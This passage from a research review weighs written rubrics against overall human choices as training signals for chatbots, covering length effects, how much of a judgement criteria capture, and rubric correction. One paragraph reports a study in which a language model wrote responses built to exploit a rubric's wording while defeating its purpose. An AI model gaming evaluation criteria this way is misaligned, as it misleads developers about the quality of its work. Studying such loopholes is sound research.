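Solving the equations gives L, the effect of length, as 13.3 percentage points and Q, the effect of everything else, as 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about two thirds of the excellent documents' original lead over chance (13.3 of 20.3 points). The estimate of this share is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

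Under the model, the excellent document would win 57.0% of comparisons if neither document had a length advantage. This is a little above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Much of the advantage of direct comparison could therefore come from length. But length isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and rewriting a document may improve it.

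The label "excellent" means only that the prompt asked for excellent work. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience picked the higher-level document in 55.7% of comparisons, less often than any other group. They may have been less accurate or valued something that the prompts didn't vary.

### How much do written criteria leave out?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset to measure what written criteria miss. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts and built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a project accepted a programmer's changes and how many upvotes a joke received.

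For each task, the researchers used four automatic methods to find criteria, including one based on the sparse autoencoders that can find features in preference data. They turned the criteria into computer programs where possible and into instructions for an LLM judge. One model then predicted people's judgements from the resulting scores alone. Another also read the texts and learned directly from the judgements, so it could pick up qualities that none of the criteria described. The researchers calculated

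share captured by the criteria = (AUC from the criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

The share is the criteria model's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) divided by the full model's improvement. For upvotes on short stories from Reddit, the AUC was 0.665 with the criteria and 0.792 with the full model, so the share was 57%.

The criteria captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and tasks within a field differed widely. In coding, the criteria missed 8% on one task and 28% on another. The table gives some examples.

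| Judgement | Share captured by the criteria |
|---|---|
| Editors' lists of the best stories | No gap |
| Upvotes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Upvotes on short stories | 57% |

The criteria tended to capture less of a judgement when more people contributed to it. This may be because a large community develops shared standards that its members learn by taking part and rarely write down.

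A gap like this could simply mean that the researchers hadn't found enough criteria. To check, they estimated how much further searching could add:

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new. If each further round added 20% as much as the one before, all future rounds together would add 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001. Ecologists similarly use how often they catch new animals to estimate how many they haven't seen.

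The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, so a rare but important criterion found later could push the improvement past the predicted limit. The researchers tested the formula by stopping searches early at 30 points, and the later improvement stayed within the limit every time. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668. However, the limit covers only criteria that the automatic methods could eventually propose, and a novelist might suggest others.

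Clues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a story, could also inflate the full model's AUC. The researchers looked for such clues and corrected for them, which lowered the full model's AUC on the Reddit stories from 0.79 towards 0.73. If the AUC from the criteria stayed the same, the criteria's share would rise from 57% to about 72%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on these corrections.

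Two annotators read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. The gap may therefore arise because these qualities are hard to score, not because they are hard to describe. An LLM judge that reads one paper can't easily tell whether its idea is new, whereas the full model was trained on thousands of papers from the same field.

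The gap still affects which texts a model selects. When the two models picked different papers as the most cited in a group, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. When they disagreed about which answer had been accepted on a mathematics forum, it was right 1.4 times as often.

None of these texts is a chatbot's answer, although answers on programming and mathematics forums are similar. The nearest comparison for chatbots is Movva and colleagues' study, in which the share captured by automatically found features varied widely between datasets. The gap for chatbots therefore probably also depends on who is choosing and what they are choosing between.

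### Correcting a rubric or keeping the choice

Developers can read a rubric and change it. A developer who checked the rules for the executive summary could notice the ban on headings and delete it before training. If a reward model had learned to penalise headings, the developer would have to discover this and then change the training data, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed 1,000 Arena labels. A rubric can also direct a judge's attention to a missing ending or a false claim when the longer response looks more impressive.

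But a chatbot in training can learn to exploit a rubric's wording. Roy and colleagues had a language model write responses intended to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. On average, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded against the original criteria. Rewriting the criteria, for instance to state what the judge should not reward, reduced this to 36.0%. Another model decided which attempts counted as exploits, and in a check, human annotators confirmed about 73% of its positive verdicts. Developers can look for such loopholes in written criteria, but many may remain.

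Overall choices let people reward qualities that nobody thought to write down. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may recognise persuasive force or good strategy without being able to list its components in advance. Choices can also reveal mistakes in a rubric, a check that developers would lose if they replaced all choices with rubrics. Lv and colleagues, for example, needed experts' choices to discover that their general rubric was useless.

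Written criteria and an overall choice can also work together. Yang and colleagues propose using a rubric to guide people while they compare two responses, instead of adding up its points. Hu and colleagues let their judge adjust a response's score when the criteria miss something important. These adjustments bring back some of the unexplained judgement that rubrics are meant to remove, but developers could record each one and add a new criterion when the same reason keeps coming up.
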